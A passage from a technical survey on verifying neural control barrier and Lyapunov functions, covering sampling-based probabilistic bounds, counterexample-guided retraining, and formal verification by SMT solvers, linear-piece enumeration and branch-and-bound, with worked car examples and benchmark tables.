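A bound on the fraction of failing trajectories can sometimes support a claim about every trajectory, just as a Lipschitz constant can extend a bound on bad states to a claim about every state. Boffi, Tu and colleagues (2020) prove such a result for Lyapunov functions in *Learning Stability Certificates from Data*. They count a trajectory as a failure if the function violates its decrease condition at any point along it.

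Suppose that at most a fraction ε of the starting states fail in this sense. Then every starting state is within some radius r of a successful one, by the same volume argument as for bad states. The theorem also assumes incremental stability, which limits how far apart two trajectories can get when they start close together. The trajectory from any starting state therefore stays near a successful trajectory, and the decrease condition holds along it too, at a slightly slower rate, except in a small ball around the point of rest. Inside that ball, the required decrease is too small to offset the error from the gap between the two trajectories.

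Boffi and colleagues make this claim only for starting states at least r from the edge of the region, so the balls always lie inside it. This avoids the gap at edges and corners in Mulagaleti and Del Prete's argument. The number of trajectories needed still depends on dimension, and has to grow like kζ^(−2p) to shrink the exceptional ball to radius ζ, where p is the number of state variables and k is the number of parameters in the learned function. With six state variables and ζ = 0.1, that is 10¹² trajectories per parameter, up to a constant. Boffi and colleagues call such growth unavoidable without further assumptions.

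Their experiments therefore report only the fraction of failing trajectories. In one, they gave a simulated four-legged robot a random push and learned a function that should decrease as the robot regains its balance. They trained on 50,000 trajectories and tested on 10,000 others, counting a trajectory as a failure if it had a violation at any of 199 steps. The median upper bound on the failure rate was 1.1 per cent. When they instead set aside a tenth of the training data for the test, the bound was 2 per cent.

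Wang and Jungers get a claim about all future time by changing the set. They simulate N random starting states from the allowed region and record the last step, t*, at which any trajectory leaves it. Their set consists of all states that stay in the region for t* steps. With confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N, the states in this set that leave later make up at most a fraction ε of the region. If they made up a larger fraction, the sample would probably have included one, and t* would have been larger.

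For ε = 0.001 and β = 0.05, this takes 2,995 trajectories. A simpler rule, which stops at the first step where no sampled trajectory leaves, would need 9,899 by their earlier theorem and would establish only one-step almost-invariance. Following the trajectories for longer therefore gives a stronger result and requires fewer of them.

This result has two practical drawbacks. First, nobody can simulate a trajectory forever, so the program treats a trajectory as permanently safe once it has stayed in the region for a long time and begun to repeat itself or settle. Second, the set has no formula, so checking whether a state belongs to it requires simulating the system for t* steps or using an approximation built from a second, larger sample.

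### One controller, one horizon, one simulator

A rollout tests only the controller used in it. For the over-optimistic car candidate, rollouts with full braking fail 3 per cent of the time, while those with the steady driver and the filter fail at least 94 per cent of the time. A designer who relies on rollouts has to choose which drivers to simulate and may leave out the dangerous one. But if the barrier condition holds at every state, a filter that meets the conditions of the invariance theorem keeps any driver safe.

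The choice of starting states matters for the same reason. Suppose full braking is only a backup that takes over when the car reaches the boundary of the claimed safe set. The 3 per cent figure is for braking that begins at a state drawn uniformly from the set, but the backup always begins at h = 0, where no moving car can stop in time. The bounds of Lin and Bansal likewise apply when the learned controller runs from the start. Testing it as a backup would require rollouts that start under the other controller and include the handover.

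The horizon T also limits the conclusion. If the rollouts of the steady driver last only two seconds, only about 28 per cent end in a crash, because most of the cars have not reached the wall yet. A finite rollout is enough if it ends in a set that the system cannot leave. Under full braking, the car stops within two seconds and stays where it is, so a two-second rollout covers all future time. With random disturbances, such a set may not exist. According to *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026), a state can have a positive probability of staying safe forever only if the safe region contains a set that no disturbance can push the system out of.

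Finally, rollouts follow the simulator's dynamics, and even the numerical method can change the count. If a simulator advances the braking car in 0.1-second steps and updates the speed before the position, it underestimates the stopping distance, and the share of starting states counted as doomed is 1.9 per cent instead of 3 per cent.

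## Retraining after a failed check

A trained candidate often fails its first check, but the states where it fails make good training data. Many methods therefore alternate between a learner and a checker. The learner trains the network on a set of states, and the checker looks for counterexamples. If the checker finds any, the learner adds them to the training set and trains again. Dawson and colleagues point out that a check that runs only once, after training, does little to guide training. If the checker is a formal verifier, the loop can end in a proof. A checker that samples needs less computation, but a round without counterexamples doesn't prove that none exist.

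### Where to look for counterexamples

A state is bad if h ≥ 0 but even the best input gives h' < −κh. If the best available h' is never below −M, all bad states lie in the band 0 ≤ h < M/κ, close to the boundary of the claimed safe set, so the checker only has to search there.

For the over-optimistic car candidate, h = d − v²/5 with κ = 100, the best available h' is −v/5. At speeds up to 4 m/s, M is 0.8 and the band is 8 millimetres thick, and half the states in it are bad. Ten random draws from the band include at least one bad state 99.9 per cent of the time, whereas 1,000 draws from the whole claimed safe set include none 64 per cent of the time.

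The checker can also use gradient descent on the margin m = 100h − v/5, which falls as the car speeds up or gets closer to the wall. If the search stays inside the claimed safe set, it ends in the bad layer from almost any starting state.

Liu and colleagues combine the two ideas for their quadcopter. In each round, the checker takes 500 states on the boundary h = 0, half new random draws and half left over from the previous round. It moves each state 20 steps along the boundary in the direction that lowers the best available h' most steeply. The learner then adjusts the network to raise h' at the worst of these states.

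Training on one counterexample at a time never finished, because a correction at one state can create a failure at another. Training took 2.5 hours with batches of 10 states and 1.9 hours with 50 or 100, but 11 hours with 500, because drawing boundary states is slow. Training can also remove counterexamples by shrinking the network's safe set, so Liu and colleagues add a term that rewards a larger set. At its highest weight, this term more than tripled the set's volume.

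In their final test, Liu and colleagues sampled 10,000 boundary states nearly uniformly, and 99 per cent passed. At the states that failed, h fell at an average rate of 1.75 under the best input. A longer search, with 10,000 states and 50 steps, found a state where h fell at 15.19, almost nine times that average. Liu and colleagues describe such severe failures as rare, which is consistent with the uniform sample, but the sample's average does not indicate how severe the worst failure is.

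A search that follows the slope of the margin can still miss failures. If the margin has a narrow dip, the slope at states outside the dip doesn't lead the search into it.

### Why these states do not count in the binomial bound

A search selects states by their margins, so they are not the independent draws that the binomial bound requires. For the car candidate, nearly all of 1,000 searches would end in a bad state, although only 0.045 per cent of the claimed safe set is bad.

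The more dangerous mistake is to count searched states as passes. Suppose 500 searches of 20 steps each find no bad state. Only the 500 starting states are independent draws, so ε is 2.7 per cent at β = 10⁻⁶. Treating all 10,000 tested states as independent would wrongly give 0.14 per cent. If half of the starting states come from the previous round, as in the quadcopter training, even 2.7 per cent is too optimistic.

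If the designer fixes the band near the boundary before drawing the test states, random draws from the band can bound the fraction of it that is bad. If M is a true bound, there are no bad states outside the band, so multiplying the band's bound by its share of the claimed safe set gives a bound for the whole set. For the car, the band is 0.09 per cent of the set, so an ε of 10⁻⁴ in the band becomes 9 × 10⁻⁸ overall. Rejection sampling needs about 1,100 draws from the set to get each state in the band.

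A designer who trains on the worst cases in a sample can still get a bound from the same sample, though a looser one, by using the compression argument, as in *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis*.

### CP-NCBF

CP-NCBF, the method of Tayal and colleagues, measures how badly the candidate fails and retrains it with a safety margin of that size. Retraining therefore uses a single number instead of a list of counterexamples.

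1. Train the network in the ordinary way, with no extra margin.
2. Draw N independent states from the whole state space and score each one. The score is the largest of three violations: −h if the state is in the required safe set, h plus a small constant if it is unsafe, and −(h' + κh) under the input that the safety filter chooses.
3. Sort the scores from highest to lowest and take the one in place l, where l is (N + 1)α rounded down and α is an error rate chosen in advance. This score is q̂, the quantile that split conformal prediction uses.
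4. If q̂ is zero or less, stop. Otherwise, retrain so that every training state has to pass with q̂ to spare, and return to the second step.

With N = 9,999 and α = 0.1 per cent, q̂ is the tenth-highest score. By the theorem, at most a fraction ε of states have a score above q̂, with confidence 1 − β. For β = 10⁻⁶, ε is about 0.33 per cent, more than three times α.

As defined in the paper, the first violation is zero outside the required safe set and the second is zero outside the unsafe set. No state is in both sets, so the score is never negative, and q̂ is zero exactly when fewer than l states fail. The stopping rule is therefore the binomial test that allows up to l − 1 failures.

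Retraining with a margin does not guarantee fewer failures. If a candidate passes at every training state with 0.01 to spare, multiplying its output by five makes it pass with 0.05 to spare, but it still fails at the same states as before. This method also applies the same margin to h and to its rate of change, which have different units. It is a sensible heuristic, but only checking the retrained network can show whether it worked.

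#### The three test systems

Tayal and colleagues tested the method on three simulated systems:

- a ground vehicle with three state variables (position and heading) that has to avoid a fixed obstacle;
- a drone with six state variables that moves in a vertical plane and has to stay inside a square fence;
- a four-legged robot avoiding a moving obstacle, with eight state variables, five of which describe the obstacle's position, velocity and radius.

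Training used 20,000 states for the first two systems and 50,000 for the third. One baseline was the unverified training method that Dawson, Qin and colleagues published in 2021. The other was the 2024 method of Tayal, Zhang and colleagues, which builds Lipschitz limits into training and needs a dense grid.

For the ground vehicle, the unverified network's claimed safe set overlapped the obstacle. In the plotted slice, the other two networks avoided it, and CP-NCBF at its 99.9 per cent setting had the larger claimed safe set. The grid-based method needed 54 million points for this system. Tayal and colleagues say the method is practical only up to five dimensions, and they could not run it on the drone or the robot. A grid of 54 million points has about 380 points per side in three dimensions but only 19 per side in six.

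For the drone and the robot, they compared settings of 99.5 and 99.9 per cent, and the stricter setting gave a smaller claimed safe set. They chart the safety rates observed in simulation, averaged over five random seeds. They describe these rates as in close agreement with the guarantees but give no figures in the text.

#### States that pass and trajectories that stay safe

The theorem limits the fraction of states that fail one of the three conditions. It does not limit the fraction of unsafe trajectories, although Tayal and colleagues describe it as a guarantee that the controller keeps the system safe with the same probability. The observed safety rates agree with the 99.5 or 99.9 per cent setting, which is encouraging evidence about these controllers, but this agreement does not follow from the theorem.

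The theorem also guarantees little about the obstacle. The ground vehicle's obstacle is a square with sides of 0.4 in a square area with sides of 4, so it takes up 1 per cent of the state space. At the 99.9 per cent setting, a tenth of the obstacle could lie in the claimed safe set without contradicting the theorem, and at 99.5 per cent, half of it could. Testing the three conditions separately, each with its own samples, would avoid this problem.

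The drone example may have a labelling problem too. The required safe set includes every state within 0.8 of the centre in each direction, at any tilt and at speeds of up to 2 in each direction, while the fence is at 1. A drone at 0.8 that flies outwards at 2 needs an average deceleration of 10 to stop in time, which is about the strength of gravity if the units are metres and seconds. It may also be tilted so that its thrust pushes it towards the fence. Unless the motors are very strong, a drone that starts in some of these states will cross the fence, so no valid barrier can include those states in its safe set.

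#### Whether the final network is scored

The paper's text describes a loop that repeats until q̂ is zero or less, or until it reaches a maximum number of rounds. The printed algorithm instead trains a network, computes q̂ once, retrains once with the new margin, and returns the retrained network without scoring it.

In the printed algorithm, the theorem covers the first network, which the designer discards, and the returned network has no guarantee. In the version described in the text, the last network has a score, unless the loop ends at the maximum number of rounds with q̂ still positive. A designer who follows the printed algorithm can fix this by testing the returned network once more on new states.

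### Separate margins, or a lower function

*CPED-NCBFs* (MS, Dsouza and Prakash, 2025) adapts the method to barriers learned from expert demonstrations. It computes separate quantiles for the safe states, the unsafe states and the states where the barrier condition applies, and retrains with three separate margins, which avoids using one number for quantities in different units. The printed algorithm also returns the retrained network without scoring it, although the text says the process repeats.

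The theorem's stated confidence that all three bounds hold together is 1 − β. However, it divides α by three but not β, so each bound can still fail with probability β, and the union bound gives a confidence of only 1 − 3β. Dividing β by three as well would fix this. The theorem also requires independent samples, but some of the data come from expert trajectories, whose successive states are similar.

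For a vehicle with three state variables, they compared safety rates with those of a network trained with a fixed margin.

| Training samples | CPED-NCBFs | Fixed margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.8% | 90.5% |
| 5,000 | 99.1% | 98.1% |
| 10,000 | 99.4% | 99.7% |

The measured margins helped most when data were scarce. MS and colleagues report simulating 100 trajectories, but rates such as 90.5 per cent cannot be simple counts out of 100. With so few trajectories, the difference in the last row is too small to interpret.

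A designer can also correct a candidate without retraining it. *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) estimates an error δ by conformal prediction and subtracts it from the learned function h. This shrinks the claimed safe set. The gradient, and therefore h', stays the same, but κh falls by κδ, so the barrier margin falls at every state.

Subtracting 0.8 from the over-optimistic car candidate leaves only states from which full braking prevents a collision, but the barrier condition still fails in an equally thick layer along the new boundary. The shift can therefore correct a claim about which states are safe under a given controller, but it does not turn an invalid candidate into a CBF.

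### The statistical cost of repetition

Suppose a candidate fails at 20 of 138,149 test states. The designer adds those 20 states to the training data, retrains and repeats the test on the same sample. The new network may pass at every sampled state because training corrected it at those 20, while just as many bad states remain elsewhere. The zero-failure formula would still give an ε of 10⁻⁴, but the test no longer supports that number.

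Retraining with q̂ also uses information from the test sample, though less of it. Reusing the sample is harmless only if the learner receives nothing except that the last candidate failed, because the sequence of candidates then does not depend on which states are in the sample.

Drawing new states in every round solves this problem, but a loop that runs long enough may still, by luck, accept a candidate with too many bad states. Such a candidate passes a single test with probability at most β, so the probability that the loop accepts one over J rounds can be as high as Jβ.

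The designer can prevent this by giving round j a failure probability of

β_j = β / (j(j + 1)).

Since 1/(j(j + 1)) = 1/j − 1/(j + 1), the terms cancel in pairs and the sum over all rounds is β. The bound then holds for the whole run, and the designer does not have to limit the number of rounds in advance.

Leaving the number of rounds open requires few extra states because the sample size grows only logarithmically as β shrinks. For ε = 10⁻⁴ and a total β of 10⁻⁶, a test with no failures allowed needs about 145,000 states in the first round, 185,000 in the tenth and 230,000 in the hundredth. Ten full rounds take 1.71 million states, compared with 1.61 million if the designer had planned for exactly ten and divided β equally. In practice the total is lower because each test can stop at the first failure. The designer can then add the states from a failed test to the training data, as long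 as the next test uses newly sampled states.

Control theorists worked out how to bound the total probability of error over repeated rounds before neural barriers became common. *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (2013) describes a family of algorithms that propose a design, test it on random samples and try again if it fails. The designer may allow some violations in each round, and chooses the sample sizes so that, with confidence of at least 1 − β over all rounds, any accepted design meets the required accuracy. *Sequential Randomized Algorithms for Convex Optimization in the Presence of Uncertainty* (2013) likewise requires new samples in every round, for both design and testing, and states its guarantee for all rounds together.

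CP-NCBF draws new states each time it computes a score, so the loop described in its text avoids the first problem. But its theorem covers a single test, and the paper does not divide β among the rounds.

### Adding samples where a proof fails

With a Lipschitz bound, the program can use counterexamples freely, because the conclusion does not depend on how it chose its samples. *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis* (Hsieh, Waga and Suenaga, 2025) uses this approach for Lyapunov functions. The method assumes that the formula for f in the system x' = f(x) is unknown, but that a program can measure f at any chosen state and that f has a known Lipschitz constant L.

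The candidate V does have a formula, so the program knows its gradient everywhere. A measurement ȳ = f(x̄) at one state then limits the rate of change of V at any other state x:

V' ≤ ∇V(x)·ȳ + L‖∇V(x)‖‖x − x̄‖.

The program connects the sampled states into a mesh of triangles, or their equivalents in higher dimensions. For each triangle, a solver looks for a state where none of the bounds from the corners is negative. If no such state exists, V falls everywhere in that triangle. If the solver finds one, the program measures f there. If V does not fall there, the state is a true counterexample, and the learner must propose a new candidate. If V falls, the mesh was too coarse, and the program adds the state as a new corner.

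The samples accumulate where the proof is difficult. For the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard test system with two state variables, the method needed fewer than 500 samples. An earlier method used 9 million evenly spaced samples. The widest triangle in the final mesh was about 25 times as wide as the narrowest.

The savings shrink when L is large or the system has more state variables. For a pendulum with a neural controller, L was around 10,000, and the method stopped after 78,182 samples without a proof, although a separate check using the system's formula confirmed that the candidate was valid. For one system with three state variables, the method reached the limit of 500,000 samples even on the smallest region tested, although that candidate was also valid.

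The same bound, with the inequality reversed, would apply to h' for a barrier under a fixed controller. But a neural barrier would make the solver's task much harder, because the formula in each triangle would contain the whole network. Hsieh and colleagues prove that their loop always ends, but the proof requires candidates that are linear in their parameters, which rules out most neural networks. They also doubt that the loop is suitable for designing controllers, because they suspect the resulting controllers would barely satisfy the condition.

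## Formal verification of neural barrier functions

A formal verifier works with the formulas for the network and the dynamics, so it can check every state in the region without sampling. A successful run proves that the barrier condition holds throughout the region, with no violation fraction ε or failure probability β. The designer must supply the equations of motion, f and g, so a simulator alone is not enough.

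The verifier has to rule out both bad states and unsafe states with h ≥ 0. The closed formula for m makes this much easier. Without it, the verifier would have to prove that for every state some input works, and statements that combine "for every" with "there exists" are far harder for solvers to handle than statements about states alone.

### Searching for a bad state with an SMT solver

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver takes a logical formula built from equations and inequalities and looks for values of the variables that make it true. To verify a barrier, the designer uses the solver to search the region for a state x that violates the barrier condition, with h(x) ≥ 0 and m(x) < 0. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", no such state exists, so the condition holds throughout the part of the claimed safe set inside the region.

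The choice of solver depends on the functions in the formula. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue et al., 2026) uses the solver Z3 as its example for polynomial dynamics and ReLU networks, where Z3 gives exact results. The solver dReal also accepts sines, exponentials and tanh, but works to a numerical tolerance δ. It cuts the region into boxes, discards those that interval arithmetic shows to contain no solution, and stops when the remaining boxes are small enough. It returns either "unsatisfiable", which proves that the formula has no solution, or "δ-satisfiable", meaning the formula has a solution when every inequality is loosened by δ.

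The car example shows the effect of the tolerance δ. For the exact barrier, h = d − v²/4 with κ = 1, the margin equals h, so a bad state would need both h ≥ 0 and h < 0. No such state exists, but the loosened formula requires only h ≥ −δ and h < δ, which holds everywhere on the boundary h = 0. dReal may therefore return "δ-satisfiable" however small δ is. The cautious barrier, h = d − v²/3, has a margin of at least 1/3 throughout its set at speeds from 1 to 4 m/s. A tolerance of 0.001 is too small to make the loosened formula satisfiable, so dReal has to return "unsatisfiable". As with the grid check, a valid barrier is sure to pass only if its margin stays some distance above zero.

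A "δ-satisfiable" answer comes with a small box of states that may violate the condition. The designer can evaluate h and m at a state in the box, and if h ≥ 0 and m < 0 there, the state is a true counterexample. Otherwise the check is inconclusive. Fossil, a tool that Abate, Ahmed and colleagues published in 2021, repeatedly trains a neural Lyapunov function or barrier, checks it with an SMT solver, and adds any counterexample to the training data.

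SMT solvers run out of time on fairly small networks, because the formula contains every neuron and the solver has to handle them all together. In *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions*, Wang, Knoedler and colleagues (2023) put the practical limit at around 20 neurons in one or two hidden layers. This limit is a little pessimistic for systems with two state variables, since Vertovec and colleagues later used dReal to verify networks with two layers of 64 neurons in 11 and 30 minutes. With three state variables and a network of the same size, dReal timed out. In the *SEEV* experiments, Zhang and colleagues ran dReal and Z3 on a three-variable system and a network with two layers of 16 neurons, and neither solver finished within three hours.

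### Listing the linear pieces of a ReLU network

A ReLU network is linear on each of its pieces, so the gradient of h is constant there. A program can therefore check the boundary h = 0 piece by piece instead of solving one large formula. For each piece that the boundary crosses, it finds the lowest value of the best available h' on that part of the boundary. If this value is nonnegative on every piece, and the check also passes at the kinks between pieces, the claimed safe set is invariant.

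A barrier for the car with a single ReLU neuron shows the procedure:

h = d − v − max(0, v − 2).

For speeds up to 2 m/s, h = d − v, and full braking gives h' = 2 − v. From 2 to 4 m/s, h = d − 2v + 2, and full braking gives h' = 4 − v. Each derivative is nonnegative on its own piece, and full braking satisfies both inequalities at the kink, v = 2. Two one-line problems and a test at the kink therefore cover every boundary state in the region. The linear pieces make the candidate more conservative than the exact barrier, since it requires 6 metres at 4 m/s instead of 4.

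The difficulty is the number of pieces. A network with N neurons can have up to 2^N patterns of active and inactive neurons, and each pattern that occurs defines a separate piece. The boundary crosses only some of the pieces, but the program has to find those without trying every pattern.

#### SEEV

Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues applied their exact condition for kinks in this way in 2023, and *SEEV* makes the search faster. The search starts with one state where h is positive and one where it is negative. h is zero somewhere on the line between them, which gives a first boundary piece. The search then switches one neuron at a time between active and inactive, and solves linear programs to check whether the new pattern exists next to the old one and whether the boundary crosses it. It repeats this for every piece it finds until no new ones appear. If the boundary has several separate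 parts, the search has to start again on each.

Zhang and colleagues then try fast tests before slow ones. For example, when the inputs have no limits and g is constant, a piece passes if any input affects h there, because a large enough input of the right sign keeps h from falling. When f and g are linear and the inputs have the usual box limits, the problem on each piece is a linear program. They use a nonlinear solver such as dReal only for the pieces and kinks that the fast tests leave undecided.

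Training can also reduce the number of boundary pieces. One method groups the training samples near h = 0 into clusters and adds a penalty when samples in the same cluster activate different neurons. In a six-variable model of one spacecraft approaching another, the penalty cut the number of boundary pieces from 6,371 to 627 for a network with four layers of eight neurons, without shrinking the claimed safe set. For a network with two layers of 16 neurons, the verifier timed out when the network was trained without the penalty. With the strongest penalty, the network had 13,930 pieces and the verifier finished.

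The table gives some of their run times, with the 2023 method for comparison.

| System | State variables | Network | Boundary pieces | SEEV | 2023 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darboux | 2 | 2 layers of 512 | 15 | 3.3 s | 631 s |
| Obstacle avoidance | 3 | 4 layers of 16 | 136 | 0.65 s | 36.7 s |
| Spacecraft | 6 | 4 layers of 8 | 4,918 | 60.1 s | 298.7 s |
| hi-ord₈ | 8 | 4 layers of 16 | 3,984 | 22.4 s | over 3 hours |

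Verification time depends more on the number of boundary pieces than on the number of neurons. The Darboux network, with 1,024 neurons but only 15 boundary pieces, took a fraction of the time that the 32-neuron spacecraft network did. The method handles eight state variables, more than any of the grids described so far, but the networks in those higher dimensions are tiny by machine learning standards. The method also applies only to ReLU networks, and Zhang and colleagues call exact verification for other activations an open problem.

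#### A simpler test when the controller is fixed

Ren and colleagues show that systems without a free input need no separate test at kinks. Such a system may have a controller, but it must be fixed in advance so that each state has a single velocity f(x). They prove that the set h ≥ 0 is invariant exactly when h does not decrease along f(x) on any piece that contains a full-dimensional part of the boundary. The test on each piece includes its edges, so a kink where several pieces meet is tested for each of them.

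If ten pieces meet at a point, the 2023 method may have to consider all 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 combinations of them, while the new condition needs at most ten tests. This reduction depends on the velocity being fixed. With a free input, each piece could pass with a different input, as at the top corner of the earlier diamond-shaped set. A fixed controller has only one value of u at that corner, so at least one piece fails the test.

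Ren and colleagues' method can also prove that a candidate is wrong. On each piece, an optimiser first searches for a boundary state where h falls. Any such state is a counterexample, even if it is not the worst one. If the optimiser finds none, dReal tries to prove that none exists, though a "δ-satisfiable" result is inconclusive. For linear systems, a linear program settles each piece without dReal.

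The new method verified 17 of 24 candidates and refuted the other seven, across four systems with two to six state variables. The 2023 method verified five of the same candidates, reached no conclusion on 13 and crashed on six. Those five verifications are valid only if a nonlinear optimiser found the true minimum on every piece, which is hard to confirm. The new method was faster in all but one of the runs that both methods completed.

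The larger runs still took hours. With six state variables, verifying a network with one layer of 20 neurons took 5.5 hours, and refuting one with two layers of 12 took 8.6 hours. With three state variables, a network with two layers of 96 neurons also took 5.5 hours. These times are longer than those in *SEEV*, but the systems and networks differ, and Ren and colleagues compared their method only with the 2023 method.

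### Bounding the margin over a whole cell

Branch and bound divides the region into cells and computes a guaranteed lower bound on the margin m over each, without needing an exact description of the network. If the bound is nonnegative, the condition holds at every state in the cell. If it is negative, the true margin may still be positive, so the program splits the cell and bounds each part separately, which usually gives tighter bounds.

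The simplest bounds are intervals. For the cautious car barrier with κ = 1, the margin has three terms:

m = −v + 4v/3 + (d − v²/3).

In the cell with d from 3 to 4 metres and v from 2 to 3 m/s, the first term is at least −3, the second at least 2.67 and the third at least 0, so m is at least −0.33. Because this bound is negative, it does not show whether the cell passes. If the cell is split at 2.5 m/s, the same calculation gives lower bounds of 1.08 for the slower half and 0.33 for the faster half, so both pass.

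The true minimum over the original cell is 1. The interval bound was lower because it used a speed of 3 m/s in the first term and 2 m/s in the second, although both terms refer to the same car. Linear bounds avoid much of this loss by keeping v as a variable. The first two terms add up to v/3. On this cell v² is at most 5v − 6, the straight line through its values at the two ends, so

m ≥ d + v/3 − (5v − 6)/3 = d − 4v/3 + 2.

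The right-hand side is smallest at d = 3 and v = 3, where it equals 1. The cell passes without a split, and the bound is exact here.

#### Linear bounds through a network

For a network, the program has to find such a line automatically. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, does this. It breaks the whole expression, including the network and the dynamics, into elementary steps such as additions, products and activations. For each nonlinear step, it finds two linear functions that bound the step from below and above over the range its input can take in the cell.

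For a ReLU whose input ranges from ℓ < 0 to u > 0, the upper line runs from (ℓ, 0) to (u, u), and the lower line passes through the origin with any slope between 0 and 1. To get a lower bound on the output, the program works backwards from the output to the input, replacing each nonlinear step with its lower line where the step has a positive coefficient and its upper line where the coefficient is negative. The result is a linear function of the state that lies below the true expression everywhere in the cell. Its minimum over a box lies at a corner, as the best input does in the formula for m.

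This takes about as long as computing a gradient, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of cells at once. If a cell needs splitting, the program can halve its longest side. Halving the side with the largest product of length and coefficient in the linear bound often works better, because the bound varies most in that direction.

The verifier accepts only boxes, but the barrier condition m ≥ 0 applies only where h ≥ 0. Requiring m ≥ 0 on the whole box would reject many valid barriers, so Li and colleagues rewrite such conditions to require h < 0 or m ≥ 0 at each state. A cell passes if the bounds prove h < 0 throughout the cell or m ≥ 0 throughout the cell. Cells that the boundary crosses can pass only if the bounds prove m ≥ 0 throughout, including at states just outside the set. For the exact car barrier, where m = κh, these cells contain states with m < 0 however small they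 are, so splitting them never ends.

α,β-CROWN begins with a gradient search for counterexamples, then tries one pass of bounds over the whole region, and splits cells only if both are inconclusive. It reports "verified", "falsified" or, if the time limit runs out, "unknown". An "unknown" result says nothing about whether the candidate is valid.

### Branch and bound inside the training loop

Wang and colleagues put a verifier of this kind inside the training loop for networks with tanh activations. For each cell, the verifier computes separate intervals for the network's output, its gradient and the velocity of the state, then combines the worst values, as in the interval calculation for the car. It requires the barrier inequality to hold at every admissible state, including those where h < 0, which is stricter than necessary. They suggest bounding the dynamics with either Taylor models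 or sampling, but only Taylor models give a guaranteed range.

The verifier runs after every 20 passes through the training data. It starts with cells that extend 0.2 from their centre in each direction and splits the undecided ones until they extend only 0.005. The centres of any cells still undecided go into the training set. Some of these centres may satisfy the barrier conditions but lie in cells with loose bounds, so they are not strictly counterexamples, but they indicate where the proof needs more margin.

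Their main test was an inverted pendulum with two state variables and a network with one layer of 36 neurons. Training and verification together took 20 minutes and produced a proof. When they used an SMT solver in the loop instead, training reached the limit of 100 rounds after 89 minutes without producing a proof. The solver took 1.34 seconds to find each counterexample, while branch and bound took 0.004 seconds to find each suspect cell.

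They also tested several barriers on a grid of a million states. The verified network had no violations. A network trained by the unverified method of Dawson, Qin and colleagues failed at 0.0013 per cent of the states, or about 13.

Wang and colleagues also trained a barrier with two layers of 256 neurons for a robot that has four state variables and moves among obstacles. No simulated run with the safety filter ended in a collision, but they reported no verification time for this network. Covering the robot's 4 × 4 area and its permitted range of speeds would take 6.4 billion cells of the smallest size. Splitting cells only where necessary avoids most of these, but the worst-case memory and run time still grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

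### Linear bounds on the gradient

In continuous time, the margin contains the gradient of h, but ordinary bound propagation covers only the network's output. Wang and colleagues enclose the gradient in an interval, which discards information about how the gradient depends on the state. Vertovec and colleagues (final version June 2026) keep this information by deriving linear bounds on every part of the margin. Their calculation for a single cell has four steps.

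#### From the network to the margin

The program first bounds h itself, replacing each activation by two lines.

The program then bounds the network's gradient, which by the chain rule is a product of matrices, one for each layer. Each matrix contains the layer's weights multiplied by the slopes of its activations at the current state. For tanh the slope is 1 − tanh², which also varies across the cell, so the program encloses it between two lines. Each factor in the gradient now has linear bounds, but the product of two linear functions is generally quadratic, so it needs a further approximation.

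McCormick relaxation supplies one. Suppose p and q are two quantities with lower limits p₀ and q₀ on the cell. Neither p − p₀ nor q − q₀ can be negative, so their product is nonnegative, and multiplying it out gives

pq ≥ p₀q + q₀p − p₀q₀.

The right-hand side is linear in p and q. The upper limits give a second lower bound in the same way, and Vertovec and colleagues average the two. The error in the first bound equals (p − p₀)(q − q₀), which cannot exceed the product of the two ranges. Halving both ranges therefore cuts the largest possible error to a quarter, which is why splitting cells is effective. The program applies the relaxation layer by layer from the output back to the input, so each extra layer loosens the bound somewhat.

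Next, the program replaces the dynamics f and g with their first-order Taylor expansions around the centre of the cell and adds a bound on the remainder. For twice-differentiable dynamics, this bound comes from the second derivatives over the cell. For the car, f and g are already linear, so the remainder is zero. If the dynamics are a neural network, bound propagation can provide the linear bounds instead.

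Finally, the program combines the gradient with the dynamics. Their product, h', needs another McCormick relaxation. For each input u_j, the program also needs a lower bound on the best contribution, which depends on the coefficient q_j. If u_j can be positive or negative, setting it to its upper limit contributes at least that limit times the lower bound on q_j, and setting it to its lower limit contributes at least that limit times the upper bound on q_j. The larger of these two values is a valid bound. Adding κh gives a linear function that lies below m throughout the cell.

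#### Splitting triangles instead of boxes

Vertovec and colleagues divide the region into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three. They argue that the barrier condition couples the state variables, so splitting a box along one variable at a time is often ineffective. A linear function on a simplex takes its lowest value at a corner, and a simplex in n dimensions has only n + 1 corners.

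For each simplex, the bounds lead to one of three results:

- They prove that every state in it satisfies the conditions, either because h < 0 there or because the state is not unsafe and its margin is nonnegative.
- They prove that it contains a violation, for example a state where the lower bound on h is nonnegative and the upper bound on m is negative. The candidate is then not a CBF.
- They prove neither, and the program splits the simplex at the middle of its longest edge.

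The mesh ends up fine where h or the margin is close to zero and coarse elsewhere. The simplices are independent, so a graphics processor can bound many at once.

#### Six test systems

All six tests used tanh networks and κ = 1, and ran on a desktop computer with a 6 GB graphics card. Four of the systems have no input. Darboux is a polynomial system for which a standard search finds no polynomial barrier below degree six. Barrier 2 has exponential and sine terms, and Barrier 3 has a disc and an L-shaped obstacle. Barrier 4 is an aircraft that flies at constant speed and steers around an obstacle by a fixed rule. The other two systems have inputs. 2D-Control is a point steered around a disc, and Cart-Pole is a cart that balances a pole and has to stay within 2 metres of the centre of its track. Vertovec and colleagues ran dReal on the same networks for the systems without inputs.

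| System | State variables | Hidden layers | Simplices examined | Time | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier 2 | 2 | 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
| Barrier 3 | 2 | 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
| Barrier 4 | 3 | 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 s | timed out |
| Darboux | 2 | 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | timed out |
| 2D-Control | 2 | 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | – |
| Cart-Pole | 4 | 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | – |

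The method certified the whole region in every case. Where dReal finished, it took more than 300 times as long.

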